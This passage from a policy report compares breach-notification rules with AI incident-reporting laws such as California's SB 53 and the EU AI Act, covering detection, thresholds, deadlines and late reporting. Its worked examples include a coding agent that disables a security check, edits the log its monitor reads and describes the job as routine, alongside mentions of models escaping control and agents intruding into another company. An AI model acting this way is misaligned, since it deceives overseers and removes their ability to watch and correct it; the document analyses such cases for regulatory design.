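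### How long intrusions go unnoticed

The usual measure of detection is dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions the company investigated in 2025, down from 416 days in 2011. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases of North Korean IT workers who got hired under false identities.

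Companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases. An outside body, such as the police or a security firm, told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%, typically with a ransom note. Companies learned of the intrusion from someone else in 94% of cases in 2011, and that share has ranged from 38% to 63% since 2015. The median time to discover an intrusion was nine days when companies detected it themselves and more than three weeks when an outside body told them.

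Other samples give much longer times. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), an article on IBM's annual study, puts the average time to identify a breach at 183 days, with another 64 to contain it. The times differ partly because a few intrusions lasting years raise an average far more than a median. The samples also differ, since Mandiant's includes many ransomware attacks, which attackers have a strong reason to announce.

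Neither set of figures includes intrusions that nobody found. If a deadline led some companies to stop looking, their undiscovered breaches would be missing from the data and median dwell time might fall. Dwell time is therefore a poor test of whether companies are avoiding learning about breaches.

The figures from around the GDPR's start in May 2018 have the same problem. FireEye Mandiant's *M-Trends 2020* (2020) gives these medians, in days, for the company's own investigations:

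| Region | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 106 | 175 | 177 | 54 |
| Americas | 99 | 75.5 | 71 | 60 |
| Asia-Pacific | 172 | 498 | 204 | 54 |

The 2019 figures cover the twelve months to September 2019, when the GDPR was fully in force. The median for Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell by more than two thirds from the year before. Proofpoint's *GDPR More Than Halves the Intrusion Duration of Cyber Attacks* quotes David Grout, FireEye's technology chief for the region, who credited the regulation with pushing organisations to improve detection. Grout was well placed to see such a change, but his company also sold detection services.

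Median dwell time fell even more in Asia-Pacific, without the GDPR. Ransomware accounted for 18% of the cases there, with a dwell time of zero days. Without those cases, the region's 2019 median would have been 94 days instead of 54. FireEye Mandiant also names ransomware among the likely reasons for shorter dwell times worldwide. Ransomware attackers announce themselves, which shortens the median whether or not victims have improved their monitoring.

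The GDPR may also have pushed the European figure up before it came down. FireEye Mandiant thought the earlier rise was probably linked to companies discovering old intrusions as they prepared for the regulation. Just before the GDPR took effect, Computer Weekly quoted Stuart McKenzie, a vice-president at Mandiant, as saying that finding an intruder who has been there for hundreds of days is good news but lengthens the measured dwell time. A company that starts looking harder can therefore make the figures worse for a year or two.

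The case for a large improvement is weaker when the regional median is split by who discovered the intruder. Organisations in the region that found the intruder themselves took a median of 24.5 days in 2017 and 23 days in 2019. For those that learned from an outsider, the medians were 305 and 301 days. The overall median may therefore have fallen more because the mix of cases changed than because detection got faster. Outsiders also made more than half of the discoveries in the region in 2019, which would be surprising if the GDPR had mainly made companies better at finding breaches themselves.

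The American deadlines for banks and listed companies, which date from 2022 and 2023, have had no clear effect on detection times either. Mandiant reports that the worldwide median time to detect an intrusion was 21 days in 2021, 16 in 2022, 10 in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The decline began long before these rules, and Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage and the North Korean workers. A change among American banks or listed companies could also easily be invisible in a worldwide median across all industries. A proper test would compare similar companies with and without a deadline, as the identity theft study compared states with and without a breach law.

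The detection figures show that deadlines that start when a company learns of a breach did not cause a general collapse in detection. They don't show whether some companies skip the checks most likely to produce a report.

### What pushes companies to look anyway

Under breach law, a company that fails to look for breaches can be penalized for poor security even if it reports promptly once it knows of one. The GDPR separately requires appropriate security, and the European Data Protection Board treats the ability to detect a breach as part of that duty. HIPAA requires hospitals to regularly review records of activity on their systems. In 2020, the UK's data protection regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million over an intrusion that began in 2014 and went unnoticed until 2018. The regulator found security failings that included insufficient monitoring of privileged accounts and databases.

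These duties give an AI lab a strong reason to watch for hackers who want user data, a fair reason to protect model weights, and much less reason to watch its own models. An agent that evades a lab's controls without accessing personal data may not breach any data security rule.

The constructive knowledge standard is weaker in the AI laws than under HIPAA. It is also harder to apply to a lab that keeps few logs, because an official needs some trace of an event to argue that the lab should have noticed it.

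Breach law gives organisations a reason to keep good logs. According to the executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an organisation that cannot establish the extent of an intrusion may have to assume the worst case and disclose that. This can easily happen, because many companies keep logs for only 90 days, while intrusions using one stealthy backdoor lasted an average of 393 days. A hospital with good logs might notify 500 patients instead of 50,000. By contrast, none of the three states' AI laws requires a developer to assume the worst when its logs are missing, so a gap in the record usually makes it easier to say that no reportable incident occurred.

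Outsiders are perhaps the most effective check on companies that would rather not look for breaches. In 48% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the company learned of the breach from an outsider or the attackers, and in ransomware cases the attackers themselves revealed it 44% of the time. A company that expects a ransom note or a call from the police gains little by not looking.

How well this carries over depends on where the AI incident happens. If a released model helps to injure someone, the victim, a journalist or the customer running the system may raise the alarm. Criminals who steal model weights may reveal the theft by trying to sell or publish them, although a government's spies would probably keep quiet. But when an agent disables a monitor during a lab's internal coding task, no customer is injured and nobody receives a ransom note. Outsiders have no chance to notice such an incident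 unless the agent also affects people outside the lab, as agents under test did in July 2026.

This matters most for one of California's four categories of critical safety incident. That category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The only evidence may be in the lab's own logs, and the lab decides whether to keep them, whether a person or another model reads them, and how closely.

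Labs have a strong interest in finding such behaviour, because an agent that evades controls may also sabotage its assigned work, and researchers build careers on studying it. A whole lab is therefore unlikely to deliberately avoid looking for it. It is more likely that a lab would test its models thoroughly for deception in designed experiments, which fall outside the reportable category, but spend little on checking ordinary internal use, where the same behaviour could be reportable.

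### Rules that oblige AI developers to look

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a duty to look for incidents. Signatories must monitor their models after release and consider methods such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and privacy-preserving logging. They should also consider tracking serious incidents through police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must help users, companies that build on the model and other outsiders report incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the developer or the authorities.

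These measures should work well for harm in public. A hospital using a model through another company's product could report a failure that the developer would never see in its own logs. Outside reports also leave dated evidence with someone other than the developer, which makes it harder to keep a finding from the people who matter. But most of the methods are examples rather than requirements, so a signatory can choose the ones least likely to turn up anything awkward. Monitoring after release will also miss much of what an unreleased model does inside the lab.

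The Code also requires signatories to keep the information they gather on serious incidents for at least five years, but this doesn't help if a developer never logged an agent's actions. For cyber incidents, Schwarcz and colleagues propose giving the response to an incident stronger protection from lawsuits and, in return, requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence. In one version of the proposal, automated tools would preserve server logs and other evidence separately from the investigation, so that no lawyer has to decide whether to create it. This would suit AI labs well because software can save an agent's commands and outputs as it works, though it would still leave open who reads those records.

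California takes a less direct approach. Large frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. It must also cover how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. A developer that promises to monitor its internal agents and then does not may face a civil penalty for breaking its own framework, under the only part of the state's law that makes failing to look for incidents a violation in itself.

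How much the duty requires depends on the framework's wording. "We monitor internal deployments using a risk-based approach" commits a developer to very little, whereas an official could check a promise to review every action by agents that can change security settings. A precise promise exposes the developer to more liability, which is a reason to prefer a vague one. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree on another schedule with the office. Those summaries might show that a lab has barely examined the subject, but a lab could assess a risk at length without mentioning an event that illustrated it.

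Whistleblower protection works best against the other two forms of avoidance, keeping no record and keeping findings within a small group. An engineer who attended the call can describe it even if nobody took notes. California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and pass its reports to officers and directors at least quarterly, which makes it harder for senior staff to claim they were not told.

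The protected group is small. An engineer on a product team who comes across an incident may not be responsible for managing that kind of risk, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Contractors and outside testers are not employees. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the act, covers contractors and their staff as well as employees.

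Employees also can't report what they don't know, so if a lab keeps no logs of its internal agents, nobody there can disclose what the agents did. An employee could still disclose that the logs don't exist, and in California this would be most useful if the lab had promised in its published framework to keep them.

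## Deciding whether an event must be reported

A lab that monitors its agents and keeps good logs still has to decide whether what it finds is reportable. In the warehouse example, the lab confirmed on day 9 that its agent had caused the injury, but its lawyers took until day 14 to decide whether the law covered that kind of event and whether the harm was above the reporting threshold. The first decision is usually easy under breach law, where most disputes are about the level of risk, but both decisions can be hard under the AI laws.

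### The thresholds in breach law

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets a low threshold for telling the regulator about a breach. Article 33 requires a report unless the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms, so a controller that is unsure of the risk has to report the breach. By contrast, Article 34 requires controllers to tell the people affected only when a high risk is likely, so a controller in doubt does not have to tell them.

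Risk depends heavily on context. In an example from the European guidelines, disclosing a name and address is usually harmless but could be dangerous if it tells a birth parent where an adoptive family lives. A hospital that loses access to critical patient records for a few hours may have to report, because it may have to cancel operations, while a media company that cannot send its newsletters for a few hours probably does not. A controller need not report the loss of an encrypted laptop if the key is safe and it has another copy of the data, but it must reconsider if the key later turns out to have leaked.

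In 2013 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, turned such factors into a formula, which the guidelines recommend as a possible aid:

severity = (type of data × ease of identification) + circumstances of the breach

The type of data scores from 1 for simple details to 4 for sensitive data such as health records. This is multiplied by ease of identification, which runs from 0.25 to 1. The circumstances then add at most half a point each for lost confidentiality, integrity and availability, and another half point for malice. A total below 2 is low and a total of 4 or more is very high. The clinic where an intruder copied patient files would score (4 × 1) + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5. A shop that emailed its newsletter list to one known wrong recipient would score about (1 × 1) + 0.25 = 1.25.

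The formula does not determine which scores are reportable, and choosing the inputs takes judgment. But two clinics with the same facts should get similar scores, and an official who disagrees can point to the input that looks wrong. No equivalent formula exists for AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way of classifying them and noted that reasonable people may put the same incident in different categories.

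California's breach law has no exception for low-risk breaches, but most American states exempt breaches that are unlikely to harm anyone. In Florida, a company does not have to notify its customers if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably concludes that the breach is unlikely to cause identity theft or other financial harm. Because this test considers only financial harm, a company might not have to notify customers about a leak of embarrassing medical details.

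HIPAA once had a similar exception, which required a hospital to give notice only if a breach posed a significant risk of harm. The health department replaced it in 2013 because some organisations had interpreted it as setting a much higher bar than the department intended. The present rule treats an improper disclosure as a reportable breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the data was compromised. The hospital has to consider what the data was, who received it, whether that person viewed or took it, and how far the risk has since been reduced. If the hospital cannot establish these facts, it has to give notice.

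The SEC's materiality test measures how much an incident matters to investors. The SEC expects companies to weigh lost customers, damaged reputation and likely lawsuits along with the direct cost. A breach affecting a million people could be immaterial to a very large company, while an outage that exposed nobody's data could be material to a small one.

### What an organisation knows after three days

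Some of these tests need facts that are rarely available within 72 hours, as the table shows.

| Test | Facts it needs | What is usually missing after three days |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33: risk not unlikely | Whether someone could have seen, changed or destroyed personal data; what kind of data; whether encryption and backups held | Whether the intruder copied the data; the exact number of people |
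| GDPR Article 34: high risk likely | Who now has the data, whom it concerns and what the holder could do with it | The intruder's identity and intentions; a full list of the people affected |
| HIPAA: low probability of compromise | Whether the recipient viewed or took the data; whether the hospital has recovered it | Reliable evidence that nobody viewed it |
| State exceptions: harm unlikely | Likelihood of identity theft or financial loss | Signs of misuse, which can take months to appear |
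| SEC: materiality | Cost, lost business, lawsuits, reputation | Most of these, except in extreme cases |

The GDPR threshold suits a 72-hour limit because most of the missing facts do not affect the decision to report. Once a clinic knows that an intruder reached its patient database, it can no longer call a risk unlikely, even if the intruder copied nothing. A Florida company relying on the exception must predict what thieves will do, which takes longer and depends on logs it may not have.

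A low threshold is therefore quicker to apply than a high one, although it brings in more reports. Lawmakers who combine a high threshold with a short deadline often require a decision before anyone can tell whether the event meets the threshold. The American AI laws do this, and their thresholds are far higher than any in breach law.

### The definitions of an AI incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of event that count as a critical safety incident, and New York uses the same definition. The EU's AI Act lists four outcomes that make an incident serious. The table shows what must have happened under each definition.

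| Law | Type of event | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, limb 1 | Unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| SB 53, limb 2 | The "materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm, probably on a catastrophic scale |
| SB 53, limb 3 | Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| SB 53, limb 4 | A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
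| EU AI Act, outcome (a) | An incident or malfunction of an AI system | Death or serious harm to a person's health |
| EU AI Act, outcome (b) | The same | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, outcome (c) | The same | Infringement of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights; no injury needed |
| EU AI Act, outcome (d) | The same | Serious harm to property or the environment |

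Two of California's categories of reportable incident depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government.

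The second limb is not entirely clear about how much harm it requires. The natural reading is that a catastrophic risk has materialised only once the casualties or damage pass those thresholds. A looser reading would count any harm from a model that was creating such a risk. On the stricter reading, a developer would have to report an incident in which it lost control of a model and the model broke a worker's finger, but not one in which an autonomous agent stole $900 million without injuring anyone.

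Earlier versions of SB 53 covered more incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the final vote, lists changes that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. One was to limit certain categories of critical safety incident "to those that actually result in harm". Harm is easier to verify than risk, and requiring it keeps minor events out of the system. But three of the four categories apply only after someone has suffered harm, even though the law's findings describe reporting as a way to inform authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks".

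Only the deception category covers a danger before it causes harm, and it is easy to overlook. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, describes the reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that relied on this summary would not know it must also report deception.

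The EU definition is broader in most respects. A single death or serious illness is enough, however it came about, if the AI system led to it "directly or indirectly". According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the Commission's examples include a loan refused because of a flawed AI assessment and a hiring system that puts qualified applicants at a disadvantage. Neither would come close to California's thresholds. The draft guidance narrows the duty in sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure. Providers there would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and other incidents under the sector's own rules.

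The EU definition does not specify precisely what counts as "serious". Karathanasis (2024), in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, points out that the act sets no numerical thresholds, so authorities in different countries may judge the same event differently. He also contrasts the definition with the OECD's separate category of "serious AI hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AI Act has no such category, so a near miss is not a serious incident.

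### Behaviour during tests

California's requirement to report deception by a model does not apply to behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers regularly build situations in which a model has a motive and an opportunity to deceive, and they learn most when it does deceive. Without the exclusion, a lab that tested its models thoroughly would have to report far more than one that barely tested them.

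The exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception. If an agent tampers with its monitor during a test of its programming skill, the fourth limb could still apply, because the researchers were not trying to elicit deception. The exclusion also applies only to the fourth limb, so the third would cover a model that escaped its developer's control and injured someone during a test. An event outside the exclusion is not necessarily reportable. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials concluded the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face was below the threshold.

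A developer can somewhat influence the classification by how it describes its work. It could describe a long internal trial as an evaluation of the model's honesty when staff were mainly using the model to write code. The best evidence against such a description would be a test plan written beforehand that states which behaviour the researchers meant to elicit, but SB 53 does not require one.

Karathanasis notes, however, that the EU requires a provider testing a high-risk system in real-world conditions to report serious incidents that it identifies during the test. The usual requirement of harm still applies, so the provider would not have to report that a model only tried to deceive its testers.

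### Three invented events under both definitions

If a thief copies a frontier model's weights and nobody knows of any misuse, California does not require the developer to report the theft. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The 24-hour duty to report imminent danger does not apply either, because it is limited to danger posed by a critical safety incident. Even a developer that believed the thieves were about to use the model in an attack would have no clear duty under SB 53 to warn anyone. If the thief had also taken a file of customers' names and social security numbers, California's breach law would require the developer to notify those customers within 30 days.

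Under the EU's definition, the developer could argue that copying the weights is not "serious harm to property", since it still has the original. The Code of Practice avoids that argument by listing the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. A signatory has five days to send its first report.

**A model deceives its monitors in ordinary use.** A lab's coding agent disables a security check that is slowing it down, edits the log that the monitoring system reads, and describes the job as routine. This meets most elements of California's fourth category of reportable incident, because the agent used deception against its developer to subvert monitoring, and nobody was testing it for deception.

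The remaining element is whether the agent's behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The lab's lawyers could argue that the agent was only trying to speed up the build and that nothing it did could have led to fifty deaths. Its safety researchers could answer that a model able to falsify its own logs could hide something much worse. Both arguments are reasonable, and more log analysis might not settle them, because they differ on what the behaviour implies for the future. SB 53 does not specify the baseline for the increase, which could be, for example, the previous model or the lab's pre-release risk assessment.

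In the EU the same event would not be a serious incident, because it harmed nobody. The Code calls for patterns found in monitoring, including data on near misses, only as part of a report on a serious incident to which they may be connected.

**A model helps criminals attack a hospital.** A gang uses a chatbot to find a weakness in a hospital's network and write ransomware. The hospital loses its systems for two days, and a patient dies after ambulance crews have to drive to another city. California's definition probably does not cover this, despite the death. Nobody stole the weights, the model did what its users asked, and it did not deceive its developer. The second limb would need far more casualties or damage, and a cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if it had no meaningful human oversight, whereas the gang oversaw this one. If the model had carried on attacking after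 the gang told it to stop, the developer would find it much harder to argue that this was not a loss of control.

The death would probably make this a serious incident in the EU, where indirect causation is enough. A signatory to the Code would have ten days to send a first report, or two if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. According to act legal, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough for either deadline to apply, so the developer need not prove that the gang would have failed without its chatbot. But the developer may not learn of the chatbot's role until the police examine a seized laptop. The hospital would separately have to tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours of learning that it had lost access to patient records, and its report might not mention AI.

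| Event | California and New York | EU AI Act definition | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, no known misuse | Not reportable | Doubtful | Reportable within 5 days |
| Deception of monitors in ordinary use | Reportable only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Not reportable without harm | Not reportable without harm |
| Help with a fatal attack on a hospital | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Reportable within 10 days, or 2 for irreversible disruption |

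None of the three events is clearly reportable under both systems. A developer that operates in California and Europe must classify each event under each system, even though it may be working from the same logs within the same 72 hours.

### Reporting before the facts are in

European laws deal with missing facts mainly through staged reporting. Article 33(4) of the GDPR has the simplest version. The guidelines advise a controller that reports in phases to tell the regulator at the start that more information will follow. A controller can also withdraw a report. In the guidelines' example, a company reports the loss of a USB key containing customer data, then finds the key in its offices and asks the regulator to amend the notification. The guidelines state that there is no penalty for reporting something that turns out not to be a breach.

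NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for sectors such as energy, transport and health, divides reporting into fixed stages. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, mainly stating whether it suspects a malicious cause and whether other countries may be affected. It must send a fuller notification, with a first assessment of severity, within 72 hours of becoming aware. The final report, with the likely root cause, is due within a month of that notification. If the incident is still going on by then, the organisation sends a progress report and must submit the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

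The early warning is useful because it requires so few facts. The national response team should also reply within 24 hours where possible, and can offer advice. NIS2's threshold includes incidents that are *capable* of causing severe disruption or considerable damage, so an organisation does not have to wait for the damage before it reports.

The EU's Code of Practice applies the same idea to AI models. The first report must include seven of the nine kinds of information the Code requires, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the evidence of the model's involvement. The other two, the root cause analysis and the near-miss patterns, can come later. If the developer lacks one of the seven, it records that fact and reports what it knows. Developers may group similar incidents into one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. The Commission's template has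 no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, a flaw that act legal noticed.

SB 53 requires one report within 15 days rather than a report in stages, and any later amendment is optional. Incidents that pose an imminent danger have a separate 24-hour limit. The form must give "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident", and the statute does not provide for a report of a *suspected* incident. The lab whose coding agent edited its log would therefore have to settle its internal argument before filing, or assert that its model demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe while half its staff disagreed. Lawyers are unlikely to recommend the second option. It would be much easier for the lab to send a short early notice only that a model had tampered with its monitoring and that the lab was assessing the risk.

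The case for a single report is that 15 days is long enough to establish the basic facts, and a small state office may prefer one finished account to a series of drafts. This argument holds for a death with a known cause. It is weaker for New York, which adopted California's definition but set a 72-hour limit.

### Clocks for the decision itself

Another way to deal with uncertainty is to limit how long an organisation can spend classifying an incident. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires a firm to submit its first report within four hours of classifying a technology incident as "major". To stop firms from delaying classification, it also requires that report within 24 hours of the firm becoming aware of the incident.

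Suppose a bank notices at 9 a.m. on Monday that its payment service is failing. If it classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m., the report is due at 7 p.m. If it does so only at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the report is due at 9 a.m., because the 24-hour limit comes first. If the incident becomes major only after the first day, for instance because the outage spreads to more customers, the bank has four hours from the later classification.

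DORA's four-hour clock starts at classification, which could let a firm gain time by deciding slowly, but the thresholds are numerical enough for a supervisor to check. They include effects on more than 10% of the clients who use the service or more than 100,000 clients, downtime of over two hours for a critical service, and losses of over €100,000. An incident generally has to meet several criteria, and some involve judgment, but the firm's own records will usually show when it passed each number. The same clock would work badly with a threshold like "materially increased catastrophic risk", because no record would show when a lab crossed it.

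Australia instead sets a separate time limit for the assessment. An organisation with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach likely to cause serious harm must assess it reasonably and quickly, and take all reasonable steps to finish within 30 days. Once it has reasonable grounds to *believe* that such a breach has occurred, it must report to the privacy regulator as soon as practicable. The European guidelines also allow a short investigation, but don't specify a number of days.

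In 2025 Australia's Federal Court applied both duties to Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company. In February 2022 attackers broke into the systems of Medlab, which the company had bought two months earlier. The company hired a cybersecurity consultant and concluded by 21 March that it did not have to report. In June the government's cyber security agency told the company that Medlab's data was on the dark web, and the company reported the breach on 10 July. The breach affected about 223,000 people.

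The company had finished its assessment within 30 days, but it ruled out a serious breach by relying on the work of the consultant, who had monitored only a few of the affected computers. The court imposed penalties of A$800,000 for the inadequate assessment, another A$800,000 for the slow report after June, and A$4.2 million for weak security. These were the first civil penalties under Australia's Privacy Act. The company had admitted the violations and agreed on the amounts with the regulator, so the court did not have to decide a dispute over how thorough an assessment must be.

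Australian law thus makes a careless classification a violation in its own right. The reporting sections of the state AI laws don't impose a duty to classify events carefully. If a Californian lab looked at three log files out of a hundred and decided that its agent's deception was harmless, the state would have to show that the event was a critical safety incident before it could penalise the lab for not reporting it. A drawback of Australia's 30-day limit is that a company can treat it as time it is entitled to use. A limit of a few days would make more sense for an agent that may still be running.

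### A record of the decisions not to report

All these devices depend on an organisation recognising that it may have something to report. The GDPR's register covers breaches that the organisation decided not to report. An authority can check the register during an inspection, according to the EDPB's *Personal data breaches* (2025), a summary for organisations. Article 33(5) does not expressly require the controller to record its reasons, but *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a guide by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, says that a controller that does not notify should record why it assumed there was no risk.

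The written reasons matter because they record the controller's view at the time. A clinic that wrote "laptop encrypted, key safe" cannot later claim that it relied on something else, and an inspector can check whether the laptop was encrypted. The controller writes its own entries and may judge itself too favourably, and breaches it never noticed will not appear. But an inspector who finds forty lost laptops in the register, all marked "no risk", has good reason to ask questions.

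Some American breach laws go further and require companies to send the state their decisions not to notify, so officials see these decisions without an inspection. A Florida company that decides a breach is harmless must keep its written reasons for five years and send them to the state within 30 days of the decision. New York has a narrower rule for accidental disclosures by people with authorised access. If a company decides that such a disclosure is unlikely to cause harm, and it affects more than 500 residents, the company must send its written decision to the attorney general within ten days.

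No AI law has an equivalent. The closest is the EU's requirement that providers of the largest models track and document serious incidents, together with the Code's five-year retention period. But that requirement covers only serious incidents, so a developer that decides an event was not serious has no clear duty to record why. California gives developers a five-year duty to keep the passages they redact from their published safety documents, but it did not extend that duty to incidents.

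*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the broader complaint that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says one task California still has is getting the government enough information about serious incidents. A register would help with both problems without lowering the reporting threshold.

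An entry for the coding agent that edited its log would need only a few lines giving the date, the model, the control it disabled, the lab's response, and why the lab thought catastrophic risk had not materially increased. A single entry might look unremarkable, but if the same model produced ten in six months, an inspector could ask whether the lab's reasoning still held for all ten together.

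## Late reports and strategic delay

An organisation that has decided to report an event can still report it late, either because the investigation takes longer than the law allows or because a later date suits the organisation better. Late reports are easy to count where the law sets a limit in hours or days, but the counts rarely include the reason for the delay.

### How often reports miss the 72-hour limit

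The UK kept the GDPR's 72-hour limit after leaving the EU. Mishcon de Reya's *One in three personal data breaches are reported “late” to ICO* (2020) gives figures that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), released after a freedom of information request. Organisations had reported 21,705 breaches since May 2018, 7,340 of them (34%) after the 72-hour limit. Mishcon de Reya's *More than one third of personal data breaches reported late to ICO* gives a later figure from the ICO's dashboard, which shows that 37% of the 32,541 breaches reported since 2019 were late. The periods overlap, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

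The freedom of information figures do not show how many of the late reports were late for good reason, and therefore lawful. The ICO's decisions do not show this either, because it took no enforcement action over lateness in the first period and issued no fines for it in the second.

The counts may also miss some late reports. If the ICO took each organisation's word for when it became aware of the breach, a company that gave too late a date would appear to have reported on time. The Dutch regulator found that Booking.com had reported 22 days late, although the company's own dating put the report within the deadline.

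ITPro's *New FOI data reveals how businesses blundered before GDPR* reports that in the year before the GDPR, UK businesses took three weeks on average to report a breach, and the slowest took 142 days. Those periods ran from the breach itself, not from when the company became aware of it, so comparing them with the figures above does not show whether the 72-hour limit made companies report faster.

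The UK record is still the closest match to AI law among these statistics, because the organisations had to report to an agency within 72 hours. A third of the reports were late, although many of the organisations were hospitals, schools and councils, which have no share price to protect. Fear of a falling share price therefore cannot be the only cause of lateness, and it is probably not the main one.

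### From discovery to notice in the United States

The American figures concern letters to customers. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws Survey 2026* (2026) found that only 20 states set a deadline in days for telling consumers. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten had counted seven such states in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (2017). Where the law requires only notice "without unreasonable delay", a researcher can count the days a company took but has no fixed limit for deciding whether it was late.

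Bisogni (2020), in *Information availability and data breaches*, measured how long companies took to send breach notification letters in 2014. He collected 445 letters published by the attorneys general of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont, and 272 of them gave the date the company discovered the breach. After he removed six outliers, the average time from discovery to letter was 38 days and the median was 32.5. More than half of the companies took over 30 days, and 14% took over 60.

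The other 173 letters did not give a discovery date. A company that had been slow had an obvious reason to leave it out, so the true average may be higher. But most of the delay customers experienced came before discovery. Where letters gave the date of the breach, customers learned of it an average of 133 days after it happened.

Washington State should offer a better test of whether a deadline changes how long companies delay, because it shortened its own. Health Data Management's *Washington State shortens notice deadline after breaches* describes the cut from 45 days to 30, which took effect in March 2020. If companies had been using the full 45 days only because the law allowed it, their notification letters should have started arriving earlier almost at once. A change in the law does not by itself make forensic work two weeks faster, although a company can hire more investigators.

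The state's published figures do not settle the matter. The *Washington State Attorney General's Office 2019 Data Breach Report* put the average "lifecycle" of a breach at 139 days in 2018 and 277 days in 2019, mainly because organisations took much longer to discover breaches. That 138-day rise would hide the effect of a 15-day change in the deadline. The office's *2024 Data Breach Report* counts breaches, causes and people affected, but does not give the time from discovery to notice. It nevertheless recommends cutting the limit again, to three days. It cites the GDPR as one precedent, but the GDPR's 72-hour limit does not cover notices to the people affected.

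Researchers could make the comparison using the notices themselves, at least for the years since the change. The statute, as reproduced in Justia's *2023 Revised Code of Washington* (2023), requires a notice to give the dates of the breach and of its discovery, if known. But the requirement to describe the period of exposure took effect with the shorter deadline, so earlier notices are likely to provide a less complete baseline.

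### Filing close to the deadline

Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten analyzed 430 letters from the same four states and year and found that companies took an average of 44 days to send a letter after discovering a breach. At the time, five of the seven states with a fixed deadline set it at 45 days. This could mean that companies treat a deadline as a target, but the average can be close to 45 days even if no company sends its letter on day 45. Many companies in the sample sent their letters within a month, and a slow minority raised the average.

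The health sector gives a better view, because HIPAA's 60-day limit covers most American health providers. Bisogni published the share of letters in each sector that took more than 15, 30, 45 and 60 days. Subtracting each share from the one before gives a rough distribution:

| Days from discovery to letter | Health and medical providers (59 letters) | All other sectors (207 letters) |
|---|---|---|
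| 15 or fewer | 15% | 19% |
| 16 to 30 | 20% | 30% |
| 31 to 45 | 20% | 22% |
| 46 to 60 | 32% | 14% |
| More than 60 | 12% | 14% |

In the other sectors, the number of letters peaks between days 16 and 30 and then declines. Health providers most often sent theirs in the last 15 days before the federal limit, at more than twice the rate of the other sectors. With 59 letters, chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference.

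A deadline can produce such a pattern in two ways. It can lead a hospital that would otherwise have written on day 80 to write sooner, which is what legislators want. It can also let a hospital that could have written on day 35 wait until day 58 for its own convenience. The share of letters sent after day 60 is only slightly lower in health than in other sectors, so there is little sign that the limit made many hospitals write sooner. The health providers' median was 39 days, well above the 32.5 days for the whole sample. Both facts support the second explanation, though not conclusively.

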